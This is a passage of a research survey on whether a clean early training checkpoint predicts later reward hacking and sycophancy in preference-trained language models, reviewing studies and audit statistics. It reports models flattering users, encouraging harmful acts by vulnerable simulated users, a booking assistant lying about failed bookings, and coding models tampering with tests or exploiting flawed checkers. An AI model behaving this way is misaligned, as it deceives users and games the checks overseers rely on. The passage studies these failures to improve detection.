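Some datasets contain much stronger biases than the 53–47 split, and their effects can show within one short run. One source is the Olmo team's heuristic of preferring a large model's reply to a small model's, and *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* gives a formula for the bias that it creates. If the preferred model's replies have some feature at rate p₁ and the rejected model's at rate p₂, a classifier that sees only that feature picks the preferred reply with an accuracy of

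½ + ½ × |p₁ − p₂|

Suppose the larger model opens 10% of its replies with praise and the smaller one 4%. The accuracy is 53%, as in the running example, but most of these pairs have praise in neither reply and so provide no evidence about it. When exactly one reply has praise, that reply is preferred 73% of the time. The corresponding bonus is about 1.0, not 0.12. With a penalty weight of 0.1, this bonus would raise the share of replies with praise from 0.1% to about 95%, even without memorisation.

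An average over the whole dataset can also hide a shortcut. If the larger model uses more headings than the smaller one in maths answers and fewer in chat, the two differences may cancel out. A model trained on the data can still learn both preferences, because it can distinguish maths from chat.

The researchers trained several models for 1,000 steps on single-pair data and on the original dataset, in which a judge ranked replies from many models. Accuracy at ranking the training pairs was about 27% higher with single-pair data, but the models did worse on benchmarks. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points on average from the original data and lost 0.1 from the single-pair versions. For one pair of generators, a classifier that tried to tell preferred replies from rejected ones using only the formatting in maths answers scored 83%, where chance is 50%. For another pair, it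 scored 100%.

This suggests that strong, consistent shortcuts can do damage within a single epoch. The evidence that the shortcuts caused the damage is indirect. When the researchers drew replies from nine generators instead of two, still without a judge, average results improved for three of four models. But they did not remove particular features and retrain, and they did not follow any behaviour across epochs.

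### Which features a model learns first

Theory gives some reasons to expect a bias early in training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a small neural network that has to learn whether two inputs differ. Neither input is informative by itself, so this rule is hard to find. A third input is irrelevant to the rule but usually matches the correct answer. They prove that the network learns this shortcut first, and exponentially fast. As the network relies more on the shortcut, it answers most examples correctly and confidently, so little error remains from which to learn the real rule.

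The full proof holds only when the shortcut is almost always right. In simulations with a less reliable shortcut, the network learned the real rule later, at around step 500, and the shortcut weakened without disappearing. Some of the network's units then carried the rule and others the shortcut. The bias in these runs appeared early and then partly faded, which is the opposite of late emergence.

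A 53% bias is far from these conditions. In the proof's early phase, the shortcut's growth rate is proportional to ½ − λ, where λ is the share of examples in which it gives the wrong answer. This difference is 0.5 for a perfect shortcut but only 0.03 for one that is right 53% of the time, so the weaker shortcut grows about 17 times more slowly. If the network never learns the real rule, the shortcut's influence settles at log((1 − λ)/λ), which is 0.12 for the 53% shortcut. This equals the limit for praise without memorisation, because the network sees fresh examples at every step, so it has nothing to memorise.

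An earlier analysis explains more generally why a model may favour different features at different times. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues studied a linear classifier trained on examples from two groups, each with its own rule for the correct label. They solved the equations for the whole course of training and found that different properties of the data dominate at different stages.

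A classifier becomes biased early in training when group membership alone predicts the label well and the groups lie far apart. It learns the shortcut of predicting the label from group membership at a rate proportional to v + Δ, where v measures the separation between the groups and Δ the variation within them. It learns the real rule at a rate proportional to Δ. In one setting, v is 16 and Δ is 0.1, so the classifier learns the shortcut about 160 times faster. The shortcut is correct for 90% of examples, but the classifier later switches to the real rule, which both groups share in this setting.

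At an intermediate stage, the classifier improves faster on the group whose inputs vary more. The relative size of the groups matters only near the end. Suppose two groups follow similar rules, but one supplies only 20% of the examples and its inputs have twice the standard deviation. The classifier at first improves about twice as fast on this smaller group. With a small learning rate, it ends up favouring the larger group, because that group's share of the examples multiplied by its relative standard deviation is greater (0.8 × 1 compared with 0.2 × 2). A bias can therefore reverse during training even though the data stay the same.

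Jain and colleagues confirmed the main patterns in two-layer networks trained on images. In one experiment on the CIFAR10 image dataset, they varied the groups' relative sizes and found that the training curves were almost identical until late in the run. A developer who tested an early checkpoint could not have told whether the minority group was a large or small part of the data.

These results don't settle whether a model would learn a preference bias early or slowly. Opening praise is easy to detect, which suggests early learning, but a 53% tilt predicts the label poorly, which suggests slow learning. In the theory, the closest match to a late bias is a feature that is common in the data but not very noticeable. Both papers study classifiers that see fresh examples, so neither predicts what a language model will do on its second pass through the same pairs.

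### Tracing a bias to a training stage

Some developers of open models release a checkpoint after each training stage, so researchers can see which stage introduced a behaviour. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, used the Olmo checkpoints for this. In the test prompt, a user describes a harmless task and a harmful one and says that a coin flip will decide which to request, and the text stops just before the result. A neutral predictor should assign heads and tails equal probability, but many chat models assign a higher probability to the outcome that leads to the harmless task. Nguyen used 400 prompts that balanced the order of the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each.

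In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, this bias stayed flat from the base model through supervised fine-tuning, then jumped after DPO. Reinforcement learning increased it further on chat-format prompts but did not change it on plain-text prompts. The corresponding reasoning model went through the same kinds of training stages, but its bias stayed near the base model's level throughout. Its DPO data contrasted strong and weak reasoning, whereas the Instruct model's data compared conversational replies. The jump seems to be explained more by the content of the preference data than by the use of DPO, although the two pipelines also differ in other ways.

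Testing a checkpoint from before DPO would have given no warning here, but the new behaviour came with new data, not with longer training on data that had already passed a test. One checkpoint per stage is also too few to tell whether the jump came in the first hundred steps of DPO or the last hundred. The bias was a side effect of preferences the developers intended, not of a known flaw in the labels.

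### An experiment that would test the claim directly

None of these studies planted a weak bias in preference data and measured its effect after every epoch, though the experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could write 20,000 pairs of equally good replies that differ only in an opening compliment, and label the reply with the compliment as better in 53% of pairs. A control dataset would use 50%. Versions with 60% and 90% would show whether a model learns a stronger bias sooner or only to a greater degree.

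They would then train copies of one model with DPO for five epochs and count compliments in replies to new prompts, several times during the first epoch and at the end of every epoch. At a starting rate of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 replies would contain about ten compliments. A rise to 0.3% would produce about thirty, which is enough to detect the change. Running this with several random seeds would show how much the timing varies by chance.

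Five epochs have five times as many updates as one, so the design also needs a comparison that separates repetition from training length. One group of models would train on the same 20,000 pairs five times, and another would train on 100,000 different pairs once. The learning rate should stay constant after a short warm-up. Many schedules lower it to nearly zero by the end of the run, so a one-epoch run would end at a much lower learning rate than the first epoch of a longer run.

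If compliments stayed near 0.3% in both groups at a penalty weight of 0.1, that would suggest that this bias levels off at a low rate and that late exploitation won't emerge. A rise only in the models that saw repeated pairs would suggest memorisation, while an equal rise in both groups would mean that the number of updates matters rather than the number of epochs. If compliments reached their final level before the end of the first epoch, a clean result at the end of that epoch would be good evidence about longer training on the same data.

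## What a clean early checkpoint does and does not show

Nobody has yet run that experiment, so a developer who sees a clean early checkpoint and approves the data for longer training is relying on an argument with five premises:

1. The test measures the behaviour that matters.
2. The sample is large enough to find it.
3. An average over the test prompts reveals exploitation that occurs on only a few of them.
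4. Behaviour early in training predicts behaviour later.
5. The rest of the training resembles the part the developer audited.

If premise 1, 2 or 3 is false, the checkpoint may not be clean. Premises 4 and 5 can be false even if the checkpoint is clean.

### Testing for the right behaviour

The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users passed most of OpenAI's checks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), results generally looked good on offline evaluations of areas such as maths, coding and personality. Safety evaluations mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users. The small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test also seemed to like it. The only warning came from hands-on testing, where some experts said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. No deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for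 a while.

OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' unease, and launched. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April 2025. The problem was clear by Sunday, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). It began restoring the previous version on Monday.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test also relied on those ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well on all three measures. The developer in the running example would have the same problem with held-out pairs from the same raters.

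This case is evidence about what developers test for, but it doesn't show whether sycophancy emerged late in training, because OpenAI reviewed a finished release candidate and does not report how sycophantic earlier checkpoints were. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, but this explanation is not the result of a controlled experiment.

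The natural response is to add the missing test, and OpenAI said it was doing so. It also promised to treat problems with deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. These measures work for behaviours that somebody has thought of. For other behaviours, developers can have people read replies without a checklist. In this case, testers who did so noticed a change in tone that the formal evaluations had missed, and OpenAI now says it will block a launch on such impressions even when the A/B results look good. But that model's sycophancy was obvious to the public within days. At an early checkpoint, testers might have to notice a habit that appears in one reply out of 200.

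### How many replies the test needs

After the first epoch in the running example, 0.5% of replies open with praise, five times the starting rate. If the developer audits this checkpoint by sampling 200 replies, the chance that none of them opens with praise is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%.

A clean sample limits how high the true rate is likely to be. If prevalence is p, the probability that n replies contain no instance is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, or 1.5% for 200 replies. If the true rate after one epoch were 1.5% and the odds continued to grow fivefold per epoch, about 90% of replies would open with praise by epoch 5. A clean sample of 200 after one epoch therefore rules out very little about the end of the run.

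To end epoch 5 below 5% at that growth rate, praise would have to appear in less than about 0.008% of replies after epoch 1. Confirming this would take a clean sample of about 36,000 replies. The untrained model would fail that test, since its rate of 0.1% would produce about 36 instances, so the developer needs to compare the checkpoint with the starting model and look for growth.

For two checkpoints with rates p₁ and p₂, the usual formula for the number of replies to sample from each is

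n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

| Rates to tell apart | Replies per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 0.1% and 0.5% | about 3,000 |
| 0.5% and 2.4% | about 600 |
| 5% and 7% | about 2,200 |

Detecting that praise is growing is much easier than forecasting how common it will become. With 3,000 replies from the starting model and 3,000 from the checkpoint after epoch 1, the developer should see about three instances of praise in the first set and about 15 in the second. This is enough to conclude that praise has become more common. But if the developer extends the trend to epoch 5, the 95% range for prevalence runs from about 2% to more than 99%. With 30,000 replies from each, the range is still 38% to 94%, and that assumes log-odds rise in a straight line.

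Detector errors further increase the number of replies needed. If an AI judge catches 90% of opening praise but also wrongly flags 1% of plain replies, it would flag 1.09% of the starting model's replies and 1.45% of the replies after epoch 1. Telling those rates apart takes about 15,500 replies per checkpoint instead of 3,000, because most flags in both samples are false alarms.

This premise is the easiest of the five to satisfy. Generating a few thousand replies takes little compute compared with a training run, so a developer who has named the behaviour and built a good detector can use a larger sample. The formula assumes, however, that the replies are independent and come from the prompts where the behaviour would occur.

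### Exploitation on a few prompts or users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chat model that behaved badly only with a small group of users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. Vulnerable users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and the rest rewarded good advice.

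Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged the harmful behaviour, while advising everyone else appropriately. Its scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks were no different from the original model's. The scores often showed no change even when every user was vulnerable.

The users were simulated, and the model was a small one from 2024. The vulnerable users' profiles also usually hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, though the result reportedly did not rely on this cue. The experiment still shows how a model can exploit a minority of users while looking normal on average. It does not show that such exploitation comes late, and when all users were vulnerable, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

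Testing vulnerable users separately greatly reduces the sample size needed to detect exploitation. Suppose that at an early checkpoint the model encourages 5% of vulnerable users, who make up 2% of the population. The overall rate is 0.1%, so 200 random conversations would contain 0.2 instances on average, while 200 conversations with vulnerable users would contain ten. The test also needs a variety of prompts. If exploitation occurs on 2% of prompts, a test with 50 prompts has a 36% chance of including none of the affected ones, however many replies the developer samples for each.

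Developers rarely know in advance which group to test. Williams and colleagues recommend closely examining replies to the kinds of prompts used in training, since the model learned the behaviour on those prompts. AI judges could recognise the blatant cases in these replies but sometimes missed subtler ones, such as a booking assistant that discouraged users from booking after its own software had failed.

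An average can also hide a bias in the reward model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-tested a published correction for length bias on five reward models. When they pooled replies to all the prompts in a chat benchmark, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy learns which reply to a given prompt gets a higher reward, so the correlation among replies to the same prompt is the one that matters. On this measure, the four most recent reward models favoured shorter replies after the correction, and in three of them the new bias was larger than the original.

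In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) looked for reward hacking on individual prompts by comparing replies to the same 64 at successive checkpoints. The policies were about the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Abahana counted a change between two checkpoints as reward hacking if the reward model's score rose while an AI judge's score fell. In 3 of 12 training settings, the average scores never moved this way, but scores on individual prompts did. In one case, the policy recommended two real tax programs at one checkpoint and "UberTax" and "LyftTax" at the next. The reward rose, but the judge's score fell from 6 to 2.

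The count of three settings makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The hidden cases were 19 of 256 comparisons in one setting, 12 of 128 in another and 1 of 128 in the third. The judge also scored each reply only once, so chance variation would sometimes move the two scores in opposite directions. Across all settings, both scores changed in 448 comparisons. If the directions were coin flips, each of the four combinations would occur about 112 times. Reward hacking, where the reward rose and the judge score fell, occurred 127 times, and the reverse occurred 122 times.

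Abahana also reports that reward hacking occurred repeatedly on 38 of the 64 prompts, and presents this as evidence that it concentrates on particular prompts. But if the 127 cases were distributed randomly across the 64 prompts, about 38 prompts would get at least two. The study illustrates well how averages discard information, but it is weak evidence that the policies were exploiting the reward on particular prompts. Sampling several replies per prompt at each checkpoint would help separate a real local failure from noise.

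### Early behaviour as a forecast

Even a large test of the right behaviour on the right prompts shows only how the model behaves at that checkpoint. A rare behaviour can grow for a long time before anyone sees it, the policy may not have found a working exploit yet, or memorisation may not have begun to strengthen a weak bias. All six CHERRL runs that ended in exploitation were clean at step 60 by the researchers' definition. The models that Wu and Tang trained on programming problems tampered with tests less often for a while, then did so constantly.

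Many bad outcomes appear early. The therapy chatbot's bad behavior appeared within a few rounds, and models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned before they had learned half of the task. A clean early checkpoint is therefore some evidence that the data is harmless. The strength of that evidence depends on what share of harmful datasets would have produced a visible problem by then.

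Suppose a developer believes that 20% of datasets like theirs would lead to exploitation in a long training run, and that harmless data always passes the audit. If half of the harmful datasets would already show exploitation at the early checkpoint, a clean result lowers the probability that this dataset is harmful from 20% to 11%. If 90% would show it, the probability falls to 2.4%, and if none would, it stays at 20%.

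For weak biases in preference data, nobody has measured what share of the problems found at the end of training were already detectable near the start. The six CHERRL runs are too few to estimate this share, and they used strong biases in a judge. A developer could estimate it directly from records of earlier training runs.

### When later training differs from the audited run

After an audit, developers often change more than the number of training steps. They may combine the new data with other data, alter the KL penalty or add a second training stage. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI tested several candidate changes separately, and each looked beneficial. It suspects that combining them made the model sycophantic.

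Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, argue that a checkpoint which looks safer after one stage of training can be more dangerous in the next. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at three penalty weights, 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38, where a larger weight should keep the policy closer to its starting point. They then trained each version further on school maths problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the proxy reward. To measure the damage from exploitation, they divided the proxy reward and the model's true accuracy by their starting values and added up the amount by which the proxy was ahead. The damage increased with the penalty weight, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

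There are several reasons to doubt this. With three runs, damage would increase in this order by chance one time in six. The second-stage penalty also rose with the first-stage penalty, so the runs differed in two ways. The proposed cause was that a strong penalty makes the replies less varied, but their variety was almost the same in all three runs, and the paper's own derivation implies that a stronger penalty should increase it.

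The damage measure may be unreliable. In the run with the lowest penalty weight, the gap between proxy and accuracy fell to about −3 million. This could happen if accuracy was zero at the first evaluation and later reached about 36%, because the formula would then divide by roughly one ten-millionth. In that case, the measure would record no damage in that run whenever the model solved any problems. The question about multi-stage training is reasonable, but this experiment does not answer it.

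Lamparth and colleagues provide a stronger argument, this time about fixing a known bias. Suppose a developer finds that a reward model favours long replies, subtracts a length penalty, and checks the corrected reward model on a fixed set of prompts and replies. The researchers prove that the same test results can precede four different outcomes of training:

- The policy improves and no other bias grows.
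- The policy improves, but another bias grows too.
- Another bias grows and the policy does not improve.
- The policy gets worse without any other bias growing.

The four cases in the proof differ only in their starting model, and every score computed on the fixed test set is identical in all four, even if the developer knows the true quality of each reply.

A simplified version of their example shows why. Suppose the reward model adds one point for each standard deviation of length, and the KL penalty has a weight of 1. Removing the length bonus changes the average of every other feature by an amount that depends on how that feature correlates with length in the starting model's replies. If length has a correlation of −0.3 with how confident the replies sound and 0.2 with how accurate they are, removing the bonus raises average confidence by 0.3 standard deviations and lowers average accuracy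 by 0.2. In a starting model without these correlations, neither changes. The fixed test set cannot distinguish the two starting models, because neither of them wrote the replies in it.

The researchers then looked for the effect in a real training run. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using four random seeds for each of three length penalties:

| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
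|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have judged the fix a success. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the decline. It is less certain that the policy shifted its effort from length to confidence, as Lamparth and colleagues put it. Shorter answers leave less room for hedging and reasoning, which could produce the same figures without any new exploitation of the reward.

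Williams and colleagues saw a more direct case of displacement. Their booking assistant had learned to tell users that a failed booking had succeeded. After the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking instead. The new version would have passed an audit for lying.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer can tell the four outcomes apart by testing policies optimised with and without the fix. The developer has to measure true quality and every other feature of concern, and the guarantee covers only the features measured. None of the 30 published bias corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with enough evidence of this kind to establish a clean success.

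An early-checkpoint audit already does part of this, since it tests replies that the policy itself wrote. But the policy has been under little optimisation pressure by then, and the proof concerns the policy that training would eventually reach. In the running example, the remedy is to test the model at the end of the planned run as well, which removes much of the saving that made the early audit attractive.

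### Claims about a checkpoint, a recipe and a dataset

A clean audit can support claims of very different strength. A training recipe here means the data, the starting model, the training method and its settings, and the length of the run.

| Subject of the claim | Example | Premises needed |
|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint | This saved model opens fewer than 1% of its replies to such prompts with praise | 1 to 3 |
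| A recipe | Five epochs on this data, from this starting model and with these settings, will keep praise below 5% | 1 to 4, and 5 if anything else changes |
| A dataset | This data is safe to train on | All five, for every recipe that anyone might use |

Developers usually want to know whether the dataset is safe, but the answer may depend on the training recipe. In the running example, the same 53% preference can leave praise rare or make it almost universal, depending on the weight of the KL penalty and the starting model's own rate of praise. So a clean audit could be correct for one recipe, and the developer could still be wrong to tell another team that the data is safe.

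A developer can narrow the claim by approving a recipe instead of a dataset and requiring a new audit when a setting changes. Lamparth and colleagues suggest something similar for reward corrections, which they would test with at least two starting models from different families. Narrowing the claim makes premise 5 more plausible but does not affect premise 4, because a run can be longer even when every setting is the same.

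### When an early audit is enough

An early audit is worth running even if a clean result proves little, because a failed one is more informative. If the rate of praise has risen from 0.1% to 5% after one epoch, the recipe has a problem whatever happens later, and the developer has found it before paying for the rest of the run. Strong biases, such as the one created by preferring a larger model's replies to a smaller one's, are the most likely to show up this early.

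A clean result can also be enough when the behaviour has little room left to grow. In the running example, with a fixed reference model, a penalty weight of 0.1 and no memorisation, praise levels off at 0.3%. If the checkpoint has already reached that level, more training with the same settings will not raise it. But the developer needs a reason to believe that growth has stopped, because a run on its way to 90% could also measure 0.3% at a single checkpoint.

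The clearest case is a developer who deploys the checkpoint that passed. The weights will not change, so premises 4 and 5 no longer matter. If 3,000 replies to realistic prompts contain no instance of a harmful behaviour, the developer can be fairly confident that the behaviour occurs in fewer than 0.1% of replies to such prompts. Whether this is low enough depends on the behaviour and the number of users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If each received one reply, a rate of 0.1% would affect half a million people.

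The test must also match the deployed system, because the same weights can behave differently in a different setup. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, and it reduced the problem by changing the system prompt. Best-of-N selection with a biased reward model can also make a behaviour more common in the product than in the audit.

If training resumes after the release, as it did for the Olmo team's 32-billion-parameter model, the audit still applies to the released version, but the successor needs its own tests.

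## Signs that come before the behaviour

A developer has to sample tens of thousands of replies to notice that praise has doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% of them. A leading indicator, which changes before the replies do, could provide a warning sooner or with less work. Its value depends on how much warning it gives, how often it raises a false alarm and what access it requires.

### Looking for the bias in the data

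If the preference data contains the bias, a developer can look for it before training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes how Goodfire's predictive data debugging does this using the model the developer is about to train. The method runs the preferred and rejected replies through the model, then uses a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. A statistical test then finds the features that differ between preferred and rejected replies. DPO should amplify concepts that are more active in the preferred replies and suppress those that are more active in the rejected ones.

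Most of the tests used Dolci, the dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs behind the Olmo models. Goodfire reports that the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in what the models learned (R² = 0.9). The method also revealed that the model had begun to praise users who asked profound-sounding but nonsensical questions about physics, although general tests showed roughly no change in sycophancy after DPO. An audit with general prompts could have missed this narrow form of flattery at any checkpoint.

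The team also planted a behaviour to see whether the method would find it. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the fine-tuning prompts and the preferred replies to 5% of the DPO prompts to mention goblins, leaving the rejected replies neutral. The trained model brought up goblins in about half of its replies to unrelated prompts. Goodfire says that its pipeline identified the cause and removed the effect. Bhalla and colleagues tested the removal on four more traits, including cheerfulness and overconfidence, but they located each trait inside the model with a separate dataset made for the purpose. Those tests are evidence that the repairs work, but they don't show that the method would have discovered the traits unaided.

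Every planted pair favoured the trait, so a weaker bias would be much harder to find. Suppose that 1% of Dolci's pairs, or 2,600, differ in opening praise, and raters prefer the flattering reply in 53% of them. A developer who screens 10,000 concepts has to set a strict significance level to avoid many false positives. With a standard correction for that many tests, the developer would have about a 7% chance of detecting this bias. If the developer had thought of praise beforehand and tested only for that, the chance would be about 86%.

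A prediction from the data gives the longest possible warning, because it is made before training starts. It requires the preference pairs and the model's weights, and it predicts what DPO will amplify but not the step at which the change will appear. R² also doesn't measure how often the method raises false alarms, so a method can predict the large changes well and still flag many concepts that never cause trouble.

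The results have little independent confirmation. Ai2 (2026), which built Olmo and Dolci, published an account of how the researchers used its public checkpoints, training recipes and individual preference pairs. The account describes Goodfire's results but does not report a repeat of them. Xiao and Aranguri's study of OLMo 2 also traced a behaviour to particular preference pairs, using a different method, but Aranguri co-wrote *Anatomy of Post-Training* as well. Because the data and checkpoints are public, another group could repeat the test.

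### Simulating the run

*SimHack* predicts, before a reinforcement learning run starts, when exploitation will take over. The experiments trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with one of two known loopholes, which let the model either supply its own weak tests or hard-code the answers to the visible examples. They covered 325 runs under 33 recipes and used about 9,000 GPU hours. The paper defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the replies exploit the loophole, a far higher threshold than the 5% in the running example.

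For each problem, the simulator keeps the probabilities that a reply is correct, exploits the loophole or does neither. At each step it draws a batch of replies from these probabilities, then updates them according to which replies earned more reward than others for the same problem. If Δ is the change in an exploit's log-odds since the start of training, the update is roughly

new Δ = (1 + m) × Δ + c

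The multiplicative term m strengthens or weakens a tendency that training has already created. The additive term c adds new change, including change that spreads from one problem to another. Both terms depend on the batch and are fitted to real runs.

If m is zero and c is constant, log-odds rise linearly, as in the running example. A small positive m changes the outcome greatly. Suppose there are only two kinds of reply, c is 0.02 and an exploit starts at 0.1% of replies. After 100 steps, the exploit reaches 0.7% if m is zero and 2.9% if m is 0.01. After 200 steps, it reaches 5% if m is zero and more than 99% if m is 0.01.

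The initial exploit rate does not determine onset by itself. In the real runs, some policies that exploited more before training took longer to reach the threshold. Changing the order of the problems, the number of replies per problem or the learning rate also shifted onset for the same starting policy. This is compatible with Lyu and colleagues' finding that exposure predicts which exploit becomes dominant and when, because they compared exploits under nearly the same training settings, whereas *SimHack* varied the settings.

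To test the simulator, the researchers fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model under one recipe, then predicted onset for the larger model under eight recipes. They compared the predictions with ten real runs of each recipe. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the correlation between the predicted and actual order of the recipes was 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of the same recipe were worse, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, probably because onset varies too much between runs for five to be enough.

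The average includes one recipe, with a low learning rate, for which both methods have an error of exactly zero. This is probably because most of its runs never reached the threshold, and the researchers record the last step as the onset in such cases. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. The simulator's advantage also nearly disappears for early onsets. For predictions of the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset, the losses are 7.9% and 8.3%. A cautious developer would care more about that step than about the median.

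The researchers also used the simulator to choose safer orders for the training problems. They designed several orders by hand and picked four that scored well in the simulator. In real training, exploitation began 96.6% later on average with these four than with four simpler orders. The hand-designed orders were already meant to delay exploitation, so the simulator may account for only part of the difference.

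The ten small runs took about 133 GPU hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model, so the method could save money once a developer has more than a few recipes to compare. But the researchers also sampled about a million replies (1,024 to each of 992 problems) to measure the starting policy, roughly 20 times as many as an average run of the larger model generates at the usual batch size. This sampling is needed only once for each starting model.

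The larger restriction is that someone must already know the exploit and have both a detector for it and reference runs in which it spreads. To forecast praise, the developer would need small runs in which praise took over on the same prompts. If those runs all stopped before praise took over, the simulator would have almost nothing to learn from.

### Estimating exploits too rare to sample

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to measure exploits that ordinary sampling would rarely or never produce. It used importance sampling, which makes a rare event more common and then corrects for having done so. The researchers write the first few words of the model's reasoning, choosing words that lead towards an exploit, and let the model finish. For one problem with n attempts, the estimate is

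exploit rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ E × p(y) / q(y)

Here y is the inserted opening, p(y) is its probability under the model being tested, and q(y) is its probability under the source that wrote it. E is 1 if the attempt ends in a successful exploit and 0 otherwise. The overall estimate is the average across problems. If an opening has a probability of one in a million under the model and one in a hundred under the source, each exploit that follows it counts as 0.0001 of an exploit.

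The openings need to lead to exploits without being too improbable under the model being tested. To produce them, the team fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits with no reasoning attached, then had the copy generate its own reasoning. Five-word openings from the copy led to exploits 4.1% of the time at the first checkpoint, compared with 0.5% for openings from Claude Sonnet 4.6, another company's model. The copy's openings were also much more probable under the tested model than Sonnet's were.

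The team applied this to GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, while fine-tuning it on programming solutions that exploited flawed checkers. The test problems involved different kinds of exploit. For comparison, they also measured the exploit rate directly, with 64 attempts per problem at the earlier checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Importance-sampling estimate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
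| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

The early estimates are too low by factors of hundreds to about 100,000, and the last one is impossible. One reason for the early errors is that openings that express an intention to exploit the checker cannot account for exploits that occur by accident. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the exploits the team examined came from reasoning without any word such as "cheat" or "bypass", so the model had apparently stumbled on them. By checkpoint 44, this share had fallen to 16.7%.

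The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The team fitted a line to the first few estimates for each kind of exploit and used its slope to predict whether the rate would ever exceed 10%. When they compared a kind that did exceed 10% with one that did not, the first had the steeper slope 90% of the time with data up to about checkpoint 6, and 100% of the time with data up to about checkpoint 14. The average exploit rate passed 10% between checkpoints 44 and 76, so the warning came at least 30 steps ahead.

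However, there were only 16 cases, six of which exceeded 10%. Eight of the other ten came from models trained on unrelated data, so the test mostly separated a model that was learning to exploit from models that were not. EleutherAI acknowledges this, and that it used supervised fine-tuning where a real test would need reinforcement learning. Ordinary sampling had already shown a tenfold rise between checkpoints 1 and 6. Importance sampling could add the most for four kinds of exploit that never appeared in ordinary samples before checkpoint 25, but its estimates for these rose and fell by factors of hundreds or more.

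The method requires examples of each exploit, a fine-tuned copy of the model, and access to the model's probabilities. Opening praise is easier to track because it comes at the start of a reply. A developer can calculate the probability the model assigns to a list of flattering openings on each prompt and follow the average across checkpoints. This removes most of the sampling noise, though it misses any compliment that isn't on the list.

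### What the model can explain about an exploit

Beigi and colleagues asked their coding model about exploits without waiting for it to use one. They showed every checkpoint the same set of problems and solutions, including known exploits, and asked whether each solution solved the problem, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and whether there was a mechanism by which it could pass the tests and still fail the task. Two AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 5, and their combined labels agreed with human annotators on 92% of a sample.

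The model's score for assessing correctness passed the researchers' threshold around step 27, its score for predicting the tests' verdict around step 47, and its score for explaining the exploit around step 103. Sustained exploitation began around step 164. The first score's lead of 137 steps is less useful as a warning than its length suggests, because a model that is getting better at programming should also get better at judging programs. The explanation score is the most specific to exploits, and it gave about 60 steps of warning.

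For forecasting, the team combined the questions into one score, the share of exploit examples on which all three answers rated at least 4. This score passed 0.35 about 40 steps before sustained exploitation. The team chose that threshold after seeing the curves, although nearby values gave the same order. A better test compares only checkpoints at which fewer than 5% of programs were exploits. Twenty steps later, the exploit rate was 5% for those with the lowest scores and 37% for those with the highest. This comparison used 200 checkpoints, but neighbouring checkpoints from the same run are similar, so it amounts to far fewer than 200 independent tests.

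A high score does not always mean that exploitation is coming. The score stayed near 0.73 while the researchers temporarily trained the model on the complete tests, even though exploitation almost disappeared, and also when they blocked all three known exploits. It seems to measure whether the model can recognise an exploit, not whether it is about to use one. That ability still matters, because exploitation returned quickly once the researchers restored the flawed tests, but a developer who had repaired the tests would keep getting the alarm.

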